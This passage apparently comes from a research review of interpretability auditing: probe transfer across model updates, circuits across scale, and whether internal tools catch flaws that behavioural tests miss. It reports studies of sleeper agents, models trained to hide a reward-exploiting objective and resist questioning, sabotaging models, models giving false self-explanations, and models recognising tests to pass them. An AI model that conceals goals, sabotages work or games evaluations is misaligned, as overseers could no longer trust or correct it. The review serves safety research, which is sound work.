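*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides direct evidence for this. The study asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether a person or an AI had written German texts. It measured performance by *d*′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. A *d*′ of 0 means guessing, and a negative value means the model ranks the two classes in the wrong order.

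Moving probes between a base model and its final version reduced *d*′ by at most 0.15 on average when the probes read the tokens of the text itself. When they read the last token of the prompt, *d*′ fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For comparison, a fall in *d*′ from 2 to 1 would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76.

Shire and Kim saw a hint of the same thing. When they read the last token instead of an average, the AUC after one update fell by 0.048, just short of Duan's cut-off for a big drop. They also changed the layer in that check, so it doesn't isolate the cause, and they regard their disagreement with Duan as unexplained. Still, an auditor seems to have a choice between a probe on the prompt's text, which will probably last longer, and a probe near the answer, which is closer to what the model is about to do.

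### When the model uses the same information differently

A probe can also keep working while the model's answers change. Laubrock tested this with true and false statements containing "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes trained on such statements separated true from false without error in the base versions of the models OLMo 2 and Apertus, and again after fine-tuning.

The models' own answers, however, improved greatly, because fine-tuning taught the models to use information they already had. The Apertus base model had a *d*′ of −0.88, so it tended to rate false statements as more likely to be correct than true ones. Fine-tuning raised this to 4.54, the test's maximum. For OLMo 2, the figure rose from 0.80 to 3.36.

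This change was an improvement, but a training experiment on OLMo 2 shows that a change can also be for the worse. Laubrock fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as written by people or by AI. The model became much better at recognising AI-written newspaper articles, with a *d*′ of 2.18. On short chat messages it became worse than chance, with a *d*′ of −0.58, apparently because it applied cues from news that indicate the opposite in chats. Newly trained probes could still distinguish human from AI chat messages almost as well as before, with a *d*′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model.

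An auditor who checked only whether the information was readable would have seen nothing unusual, although the model's answers had become misleading. A lie detector would miss a similar change if a new model still represented a statement as false but asserted it anyway.

To find where the change had happened, Laubrock swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus while they judged summaries of textbook chapters. The base model had a *d*′ of 0.43, and the fine-tuned model had −0.04. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations for the text with the base model's in the middle of the network gave a *d*′ of −0.11, while replacing those for the question that followed the text raised it to 0.41. At that point in the network, almost all of the difference between the models was in how they processed the question.

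Post-training does change some representations. In the lower layers of Apertus, swapping the text's activations affected the judgment. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represented negated statements themselves. At one layer, putting the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model was enough to produce 82% of the improvement.

Laubrock also trained a new probe on each version of the two models, using simple statements without "not", and applied it to negated ones. In the Apertus base model, the probe got the negated statements backwards, with a *d*′ of −1.43. It seems to have learned whether a city and a country belong together, which is the same as truth only when nothing is negated. After fine-tuning, the same procedure gave a *d*′ of +3.05, so the same training examples now produced a probe that measured something closer to truth. A developer who refits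 a probe on the old examples therefore can't assume that it still detects the same thing.

### Dictionaries and sleeper agents

Feature dictionaries give similar results to probes. Tsatsos describes a 2024 experiment in which Connor Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which learn such dictionaries, on base models and used them on the matching chat models. They replaced a layer's activations in the chat model with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's skill at predicting text remained. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85%, and a dictionary trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. For an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

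According to the same review, Andrey Galichin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The old dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7 to 8% less well than they should have. The old features were still relevant but became active in different patterns, which the researchers call *feature drift*. After such a change, a feature's old label may be wrong even if the reconstruction score is good. An auditor who reuses a dictionary should therefore recheck what activates the features that matter for safety.

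The closest thing to a transferred detector of deception comes from a 2024 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied *sleeper agents*, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then misbehave. The researchers ran a model on two contrasting prompts and subtracted one average activation from the other. They could use the resulting direction to detect when the model was about to misbehave. Tsatsos reports that such directions also worked well on sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they had the same base model, but not on those with a different one.

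This suggests that a shared origin matters more than a shared goal. Probes may therefore not carry over when a developer trains its next model from a random start, because the two models don't share an origin. These sleeper agents were also artificial, and a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might represent its intentions in a way that is harder to probe.

### No test of a large gain in capability

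None of these studies tests a large gain in capability. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the updates change how a model responds more than what it can do. Distillation comes closest, because it teaches a base model to reason at length. But the probes only had to recognise harmful requests, which the base models could already represent well.

Reinforcement learning would be a more relevant test, since developers use it to teach models to solve hard problems. Tsatsos tried some publicly available models that were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their activations were almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main results because they had changed too little to test whether probes keep working after a model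 changes.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a larger effect. They followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through reinforcement learning on code and tested whether a probe could still read which task a prompt had assigned to a particular item. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted to the later model reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. Some of the information had become harder for even a new linear probe to read, so "moved but not erased" may not hold for every kind of training.

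Refitted probes do better during pretraining, when a model's ability grows greatly and its activations can become easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports results from successive stages of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model's pretraining. With a million labels, the error of newly fitted probes fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the finished base model.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) comes closer to the case of last year's detector, because its probes were fitted early in pretraining and used later. One probe trained on Apertus at 400,000 steps still had an AUC of 0.74 at 2.6 million steps. The AUC of another design, which adjusts the model's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions of OLMo-3. But these probes are meant to predict benchmark performance, not to detect deception or other dangers.

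The main transfer tests also score isolated prompts, so they can't detect a shift that builds up over a long conversation. They use examples that people could label and that the older model could already tell apart to some degree. Even a perfect result on such examples wouldn't show how an old probe behaves when a stronger model draws a distinction that its predecessor never made.

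## Do features and circuits found in weaker models reappear in stronger ones?

Many features and circuits found in weaker models reappear in stronger ones, but rarely in the same place. A probe copied unchanged into a model trained separately from a random start does no better than guessing. Two methods of transferring probes between models work fairly well for concepts that both models have. Simple circuits tend to follow the same steps in models of different sizes, although different parts of the network carry them out. There is far less evidence about concepts that only the stronger model has.

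### Converting one model's activations into another's

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected models of different sizes from the same family, such as the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Their method, *model stitching*, has four steps:

1. Pick a layer in the smaller model, and find the layer in the larger model whose activations correlate with it best.
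2. Run the same internet text through both models and record the activations at those two layers.
3. Fit a linear map (plus a constant) from the larger model's activations to the smaller model's, and another map in the opposite direction. The fitting also penalises activations that come back changed after going through both maps.
4. To use the smaller model's probe on the larger model, map the larger model's activations down and apply the probe to the result.

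Duan's realignment of updated models works in much the same way, but a stitch can also connect models whose activations differ in length.

To measure how much the maps lose, Chen and colleagues ran text through the first part of a model, converted the activations to the other model's coordinates and back, and let the original model finish. This raised the smaller Gemma's prediction loss from 2.52 to 2.53. The larger one's loss rose from 2.36 to 2.66, which is worse than the smaller model's normal loss. So the larger model's coordinates could represent nearly everything in the smaller model, but not the other way round. An old probe, trained on the smaller model, can't detect anything lost in the map from the larger model to the smaller one.

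Chen and colleagues tested probes on a smaller pair, the Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, using eight yes-or-no classification tasks. In most tasks, a probe that used a few dictionary features from the smaller model did much better on the larger one than a probe using random features. Refitting the probe's weights while keeping the same features brought it close to a probe built on the larger model's own dictionary in most tasks, so the features apparently carried over better than the weights. A probe that read activations directly instead of dictionary features was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model, even without refitting.

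Chen and colleagues found that structural features mostly carried over between two sizes of GPT-2, whereas semantic features tended to carry over either well or badly. To separate the two kinds, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different subject, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. A feature for the last comma in a list is structural because it stays active in both versions, while a feature for food is semantic because it is active only for the fruit. Deception is presumably semantic, so a feature for it could carry over well or badly.

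Even a feature that carries over may have more than one use in the new model. One feature in the smaller GPT-2 switched off an *attention head*, a component that moves information between tokens. After the transfer, it still switched off a head in the larger GPT-2, but it also seemed to switch attention on elsewhere. A probe for that feature would not have revealed the second use.

### Describing activations by their distance to examples

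Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, do without a fitted map. They describe each activation by how close it is to the model's activations for a fixed set of example prompts, called *anchors*:

1. Choose a few hundred anchors. Most of their tests used 300.
2. Run the old model on every anchor, and join the activations from all its layers into one long list of numbers, *g*.
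3. Do the same for each labelled training example *x*, and measure the angle between its list and the list for each anchor *a*: arccos( *g*(*x*) · *g*(*a*) / ‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*a*)‖ ).
4. Train a probe on these angles. With 300 anchors there are 300 of them, however large the model is.
5. Run the new model on the same anchors, measure the angles for each new input, and apply the old probe unchanged.

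If the new model's activations were a rotated copy of the old model's, the angles between activations would be the same, and so would the probe's scores. A shift, however, changes the angles. For instance, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are about 37 degrees apart.

Neither method needs labelled examples from the new model, but both need its activations, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers can't use either method.

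Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B come from different companies but have activations of the same length, so researchers can copy an ordinary probe from one to the other. When Bakker and Louizos did this, the copied probes performed at chance, while anchor-based probes carried over well. They then tested anchor-based probes on a pool of models and on some outside it, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In each case they used the source model whose probe had done best on the other models in the pool. The table gives the AUC.

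| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Transferred within the pool | Transferred to GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to trivia questions | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Unsafe replies to Toxic-chat prompts | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The BeaverTails result for GPT-OSS is very uncertain because newer models rarely gave unsafe replies to those prompts. The mathematics result is clearer. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the model's representations contained the information, but the old probes couldn't detect it. Unlike the models the old probes were trained on, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its components, and Bakker and Louizos couldn't tell whether this difference caused the old probes to fail.

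The most encouraging result for an auditor is that a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on a 70-billion-parameter one. It predicted the correct answers to general-knowledge questions in the larger model with an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on that model. On the small model itself, a probe reached only 0.682. A probe trained on a weak model can therefore work better on a strong one, presumably because the strong model represents the answers more clearly.

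But these probes may be detecting the answer a model is about to give, rather than the true one. Other probes in the same experiments predicted the model's answer, whether right or wrong, and they carried over almost perfectly. In a model that usually answers correctly, a probe could find the correct answer by detecting the model's choice. This would explain why the probes for correct answers carried over less well to models that made more mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, all the probes from other models were near chance on one of the smaller Llamas, although a probe trained on that model did well. If the transferred probes do detect the model's choice, they would be poor lie detectors, because a lying model chooses an answer that it represents as false.

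A concept that exists only in the new model would be hard to notice with anchors. Suppose its direction is at right angles to all the anchors' activations. An input that activates the concept gains an extra component, *c* times the size of the rest of the activation. The cosine of the input's angle to each anchor then shrinks by the same factor, 1/√(1 + *c*²). With *c* = 0.5, every cosine falls to 89% of what it was. The old probe cannot distinguish this from an ordinary input that is a bit further from all the anchors. An auditor could at least look out for such inputs, and Bakker and Louizos found signs that probes were less reliable on data further from the anchors.

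### The same steps in different places

Researchers often study circuits using a simple task. A model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work showed that GPT-2 does this using three groups of attention heads. The first group detects that "John" has appeared twice, the second signals that this name should be avoided, and the third copies the remaining name to the output.

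Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this circuit in the Pythia models. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, had published 154 snapshots of each model from its training on 300 billion tokens, so the researchers could follow the circuit through training as well as compare models of different sizes.

Different heads carried out the same steps at different points in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after 30 billion, yet the model could still solve the puzzle. To check that the method had not changed, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the effect with that of disabling every component that could have contributed. At every snapshot they tested after the circuit had formed, the heads in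 their account generally produced more than half of the effect, and those in the last step more than 70%. The larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, used nearly the same steps.

An auditor with only a list of heads from an early snapshot would have ended up watching a head that no longer copied names, but with a description of the circuit's steps, they could have searched for the heads that had taken over. Auditors therefore have reason to record what a circuit does and how to recognise it, as well as where it is.

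All the tasks were easy enough for small models, though, so a larger model would have gained little from a better method. Tigges and colleagues thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show a different pattern. The Pythia models also share a design and training data, which successive commercial models may not.

Later studies varied more of these conditions. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of the same small model from different random starts. They matched each attention head with the most similar one in the same layer of every other copy. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.7 in layer 5, and copies of deeper models differed more in their middle layers. By contrast, the *residual stream*, the running list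 of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, was fairly stable. Probes usually read the residual stream, so they may carry over to other models more easily than accounts of particular heads.

A model's design seems to affect its circuits more than its size does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three circuits, including the one for the John-and-Mary puzzle, in six models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. One or two heads accounted for most of a circuit's effect in designs where groups of heads share part of their computation, while tens or hundreds contributed in designs with fully separate heads, and the most important of these changed between easy and hard inputs. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) likewise found different circuits for the same task in three designs with about a billion parameters each. If this holds for the largest models, a circuit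 found in one company's model would be weak evidence about another's.

A circuit may not even explain the whole task in the model where researchers found it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants and looked for a circuit in each. In all three models tested, some pairs of variants of the John-and-Mary puzzle had circuits that each failed on the other variant. Comparing the components would hardly have revealed this, because across all the tasks, pairs of circuits that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45 between their most important connections, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions.

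Circuits also leave out more of a larger model. In the Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that used about 30% of the connections at 70 million parameters but only about 3% at 1.4 billion. (Tigges and colleagues found that larger models' circuits had more components, which is compatible because the number of possible connections grows much faster.) The circuits in the larger models usually still gave the right answer, so an auditor who checked only the answers would not have noticed that the mismatch between a circuit's probabilities and the full model's roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest.

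### Do the internals change before the behaviour?

If a new mechanism forms inside a model before the model's behaviour changes, an audit can give a warning that behavioural tests can't. There are a few cases of this, all in fairly simple tasks.

*Induction heads* complete repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. These heads form quite suddenly. Tigges and colleagues found that in most of the Pythia models they emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Immediately afterwards, the models learned to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, a task that uses induction heads. Heads that copy names appeared during or just before the models' improvement on the John-and-Mary puzzle.

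Model components seem to emerge at similar points across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared copies of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different random initializations, and found that attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same stage in all of them. A small training run might therefore help a developer decide when to start looking for such components in a large one.

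The warning was longer in *grokking*, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, learns to solve new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in the network that does clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), they removed the Fourier components from the network's output at each stage of training and measured how much worse it did on its training examples. The damage increased steadily while the network still failed on new examples, so it was already building the general method. Its performance on new examples jumped only later, as it got rid of the memorised answers.

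This supports the hope that audits can detect a capability jump before it shows in a model's behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues knew which components to remove only because they had already analysed the finished network, and the test for name-copying heads came from earlier work on GPT-2. An auditor who has never seen the mechanism can't measure its progress this way.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* describes a more general and potentially more useful signal from its companion study, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026). Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token formed within the first 0.3 to 2% of training, and a spectral measure calculated for each head changed before the heads formed. These circuits are again well known, so it is unclear whether the measure would also give warning of an unfamiliar one.

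### Learning a concept from a stronger player

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts that people didn't already have. The concepts came from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became much stronger than any human by playing against itself.

They found concepts without human labels by using the continuations that AlphaZero compares before it moves. They took its activations along a continuation it preferred (*z*⁺) and along a worse one (*z*⁻), then looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which *v* · *z*⁺ was larger than *v* · *z*⁻ in each pair. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's preferred continuations have in common.

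Many of these directions might be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it. They also kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's own games could express better than activations from human games.

Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from practice, but experts seem able to learn at least some concepts from a system stronger than they are.

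This result is better than one might expect, given the argument that people can't label what they don't understand. However, the method relied on AlphaZero's search to supply pairs of better and worse continuations, and on chess to provide a clear measure of success. A language model doesn't usually produce an honest and a deceptive version of its plan for auditors to compare, and auditors have no similarly clear measure of whether they have understood a new kind of deception.

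### Are larger models easier to read?

Old tools would matter less if researchers could quickly read each new model from scratch. That would be easier if most neurons are already readable, as Cammarata claims, and especially if larger models have clearer neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main function. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, and the two sides can respond strongly to different things.) About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

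In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The increase from 1.7% to 90% is not necessarily a gain from scale, because the two figures are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out. It is fairer to compare the 1.7% with Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL itself. Hindustan Times reports that, using modern AI tools, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Network size can't explain this increase, because the network is the same. Sampling error can't explain it either, because it is only about 4 percentage points in either direction for a sample of 500.

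The gain could come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that for 5,203 of 307,200 neurons, GPT-4 wrote an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. That share matches the 1.7% figure. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail this test, for example if much of its activity is weak and unrelated to that meaning. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the tools without applying both standards to the same sample.

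That leaves a difference of 20 percentage points between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. Some of this may be due to size, since Cammarata argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons. But the two models also differ in design, training data and training length, and one estimate counts neurons while the other counts poles. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, tested scale more cleanly by applying the same method to several sizes of Pythia. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons and found that larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, though individual features followed different patterns. So scale probably helps somewhat, but much less than the headline comparison suggests.

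Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and says that several of the examples still appear to have more than one meaning. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Whether that counts as one meaning or two depends partly on the definition. An auditor should judge the label by whether it predicts what the neuron will respond to next.

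A neuron's label can also go out of date. Cammarata describes a language neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A label written at the first stage would have been accurate then but gradually become incomplete. If a neuron for one kind of deception similarly came to detect something else as well, its old label would cover only part of what it detects.

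An audit could also miss something important among the unexplained neurons. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4% of them were unexplained, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Nanda's worry about harmful combinations of neurons also remains, since even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs. Nanda calls Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

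### Which changes have researchers tested?

The evidence is very uneven across the five kinds of representation change.

| What changes | Closest test | What happened to the old tool |
|---|---|---|
| A concept's direction | Chen and colleagues; Bakker and Louizos | Copied probes failed between unrelated models, but converted ones often worked |
| A concept splits or merges | Cammarata's "iy" neuron | The old label became incomplete |
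| A new concept appears | Schut and colleagues' chess concepts | There was no old tool, so they had to extract each concept from AlphaZero |
| A computation moves | Tigges and colleagues; Bali and colleagues | The steps often stayed the same, but the list of heads went out of date |
| The model uses an unchanged representation differently | One feature in GPT-2, from Chen and colleagues | The feature kept its old role and seemed to gain another |

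Researchers have the most evidence on changes in direction and location, which are also the easiest to correct. None of these experiments followed a safety-relevant concept, such as deception, into a model that had developed a new version of it.

If the developer's new model started from a random initialisation, last year's lie detector must be converted before its low scores are informative. The developer should then test the converted detector on known lies from the new model and train a new probe for comparison. If the new probe works and the converted one doesn't, as happened with mathematics in GPT-OSS, the model still has the information but the converted detector fails to detect it. If both fail, the model may not represent those lies in a way that a linear probe can detect, and converting the old detector more carefully would not help.

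## What have audits of internals caught that behavioural tests missed?

Audits of internals have caught some things that behavioural tests missed, most importantly signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. But in experiments with planted flaws, interpretability tools have usually helped less than better prompting, and they helped least on the models that were hardest to audit. Nobody knows how often audits of internals and behavioural tests miss the same problem in a released model.

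To find out whether the two methods fail independently, researchers need to apply both to the same cases and count four outcomes. Suppose they plant one flaw in each of 50 models. Behavioural tests catch 30 of the flaws, and an audit of internals catches 20. The overlap could still be large or small:

| Outcome | If failures are independent | If failures overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the flaw | 12 | 18 |
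| Only the tests catch it | 18 | 12 |
| Only the audit catches it | 8 | 2 |
| Both miss it | 12 | 18 |

If failures are independent, the audit catches 8 of the 20 flaws that the tests miss, or 40%, which is also its rate over all 50 flaws. If failures overlap, it catches only 2 of the 20, even though its overall rate is still 40%.

Few studies count how many flaws were caught by both internal audits and behavioural tests, by only one of them, or by neither. Researchers usually let an investigator talk to a model, then add an internal tool and measure how much more often the investigator succeeds. This shows how much the tool adds, but not which flaws it would have found by itself.

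### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model and asked them to find its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Invented documents about a University of Oxford study had taught the model that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on most of these preferences and to conceal why.

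Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The fuller investigation therefore caught a flaw that behavioural testing missed. But access to the model's internals doesn't fully explain the three teams' success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success in the earlier versions of this game depended heavily on access to the training data.

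Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questioning, as described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After this training, *black-box* methods, which use only prompts and outputs, almost never revealed the objective. A ready-made sparse autoencoder contained a feature that became active whenever the model acted on one of the odd preferences, such as by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending a film. But in ordinary text, the same feature responds mostly to technical content such as chemistry terms. The researchers already knew what they were looking for and were unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team that didn't.

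Human teams can play the auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that play it repeatedly. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning.

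Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then removed the agent's access to the training data. The agent could still talk to the model and read its activations with a natural language autoencoder. In a typical successful run, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the activations across the reply, and found that the autoencoder's text described this as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when those agents had other tools for examining the model's internals. If the autoencoder never made a run fail that would otherwise have succeeded, it led to success in between 9 and 15% of the runs that would have failed without it.

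This is probably the best evidence that reading internals can reveal a motive that conversation doesn't. It still comes from a single model, and at least 85% of the investigations failed. The autoencoder also had to read the right layer. Versions that read a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models, so they would have missed the objective. (Both halves of an autoencoder start as copies of the audited model, which raises a separate question about independence.)

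The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Agents could find the chocolate behaviour through conversation alone, and the internal readings helped explain it. The researchers had extended an earlier grading rule to credit such internal evidence, which they thought the old rule undervalued, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with the 13% from 2025.

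### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the overlap because it covers many flaws. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models, one for each combination. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

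With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each had a second model write many varied prompts, for example by writing the first words of the audited model's reply. No internal tool did as well overall. Five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations.

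The results for two behaviours show how much the comparison depends on the strength of the behavioural tests. For scepticism about AI regulation, the numbers of successful runs on one of the models were:

| Tools | Successes in 16 runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 1 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| With an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations | 14 |
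| With black-box tools that write varied beginnings for replies or other texts | 15 |

The internal tools caught a flaw that ordinary conversation missed, but more thorough prompting also caught it. A study with weak behavioural tests can therefore make an audit of internals seem to add more to behavioural testing than it does.

The other behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. With a black-box tool that made the models write the *user's* next message, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to test.

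Results on the hardest models suggest that the two methods share failures. Some models were trained not to confess by explicitly penalising confessions. On these models, agents with internal tools did worse than agents with conversation alone, by 3.5 or 3.8 percentage points on average. On the hardest type, most investigations would have failed with either method, since the average success rate was 22.2% and no tool, internal or black-box, beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

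Training against confession seems to have made the internal tools less useful too, which is worrying because the training rewarded models only for what they wrote, not for their activations. But the information may still have been in the activations. An agent usually follows up a hint from an internal tool by questioning the model, and the training had made questioning less productive.

The investigating agent may also have been at fault. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. For a model that became steadily more excitable, summaries of its conversations described the behaviour, but the agent mistook it for excessive agreeableness. In both cases, an investigator who made better use of the tool's evidence might have caught the flaw.

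Behavioural audits can lose evidence in the same way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations with each of the three saboteurs and two harmless models. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A person who read the most suspicious conversations identified all three within two hours. The auditor had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the averages obscured it.

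### When does an internal reading add information?

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling how honestly models explain themselves. It trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might violate a safety policy when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70, and ignore the other seven facts it received. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to describe a false rule confidently. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

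When the model explained its true rule, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, measuring how strongly each fact influenced the decision inside the network improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

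gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

A tool can help an investigator, however skilled, only if its output provides information about the model's decision on a new input beyond what the input itself, the decisions already seen and the model's explanation provide. Describing the activations accurately isn't enough. This may be why most of the tools failed. Their outputs mainly reflected what was in the input, which the agent could already read. The tools that helped picked out which facts drove the decision.

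The rules involved at most four facts and the model had 2 billion parameters, so larger models could give different results. But the experiment supports a fairly general expectation that auditing internals adds the most when a model's account of itself is missing or false.

### DeepMind's results for sparse autoencoders

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a simpler internal tool, at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The probes also needed little compute, so the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality datasets.

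This counts against sparse autoencoders rather than against reading internals, since a linear probe also reads activations. But in the auditing game, nobody could have trained a probe to detect the exploitation of reward models without already suspecting it. Sparse autoencoders were meant to help with such unknown flaws, but they didn't help either in the game without training data. For example, they identified a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying objective.

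### Recognising a test without saying so

The clearest success of internal readings in released models concerns a weakness of behavioural testing, which is that a misaligned model can recognise the tests and behave well during them. Suppose such a model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognised none, it would pass ten independent tests only about 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 30% chance that it recognises the whole set and behaves well throughout, it would pass all ten about 30% of the time. Adding a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly change that, because a model that recognised the set would pass those too.

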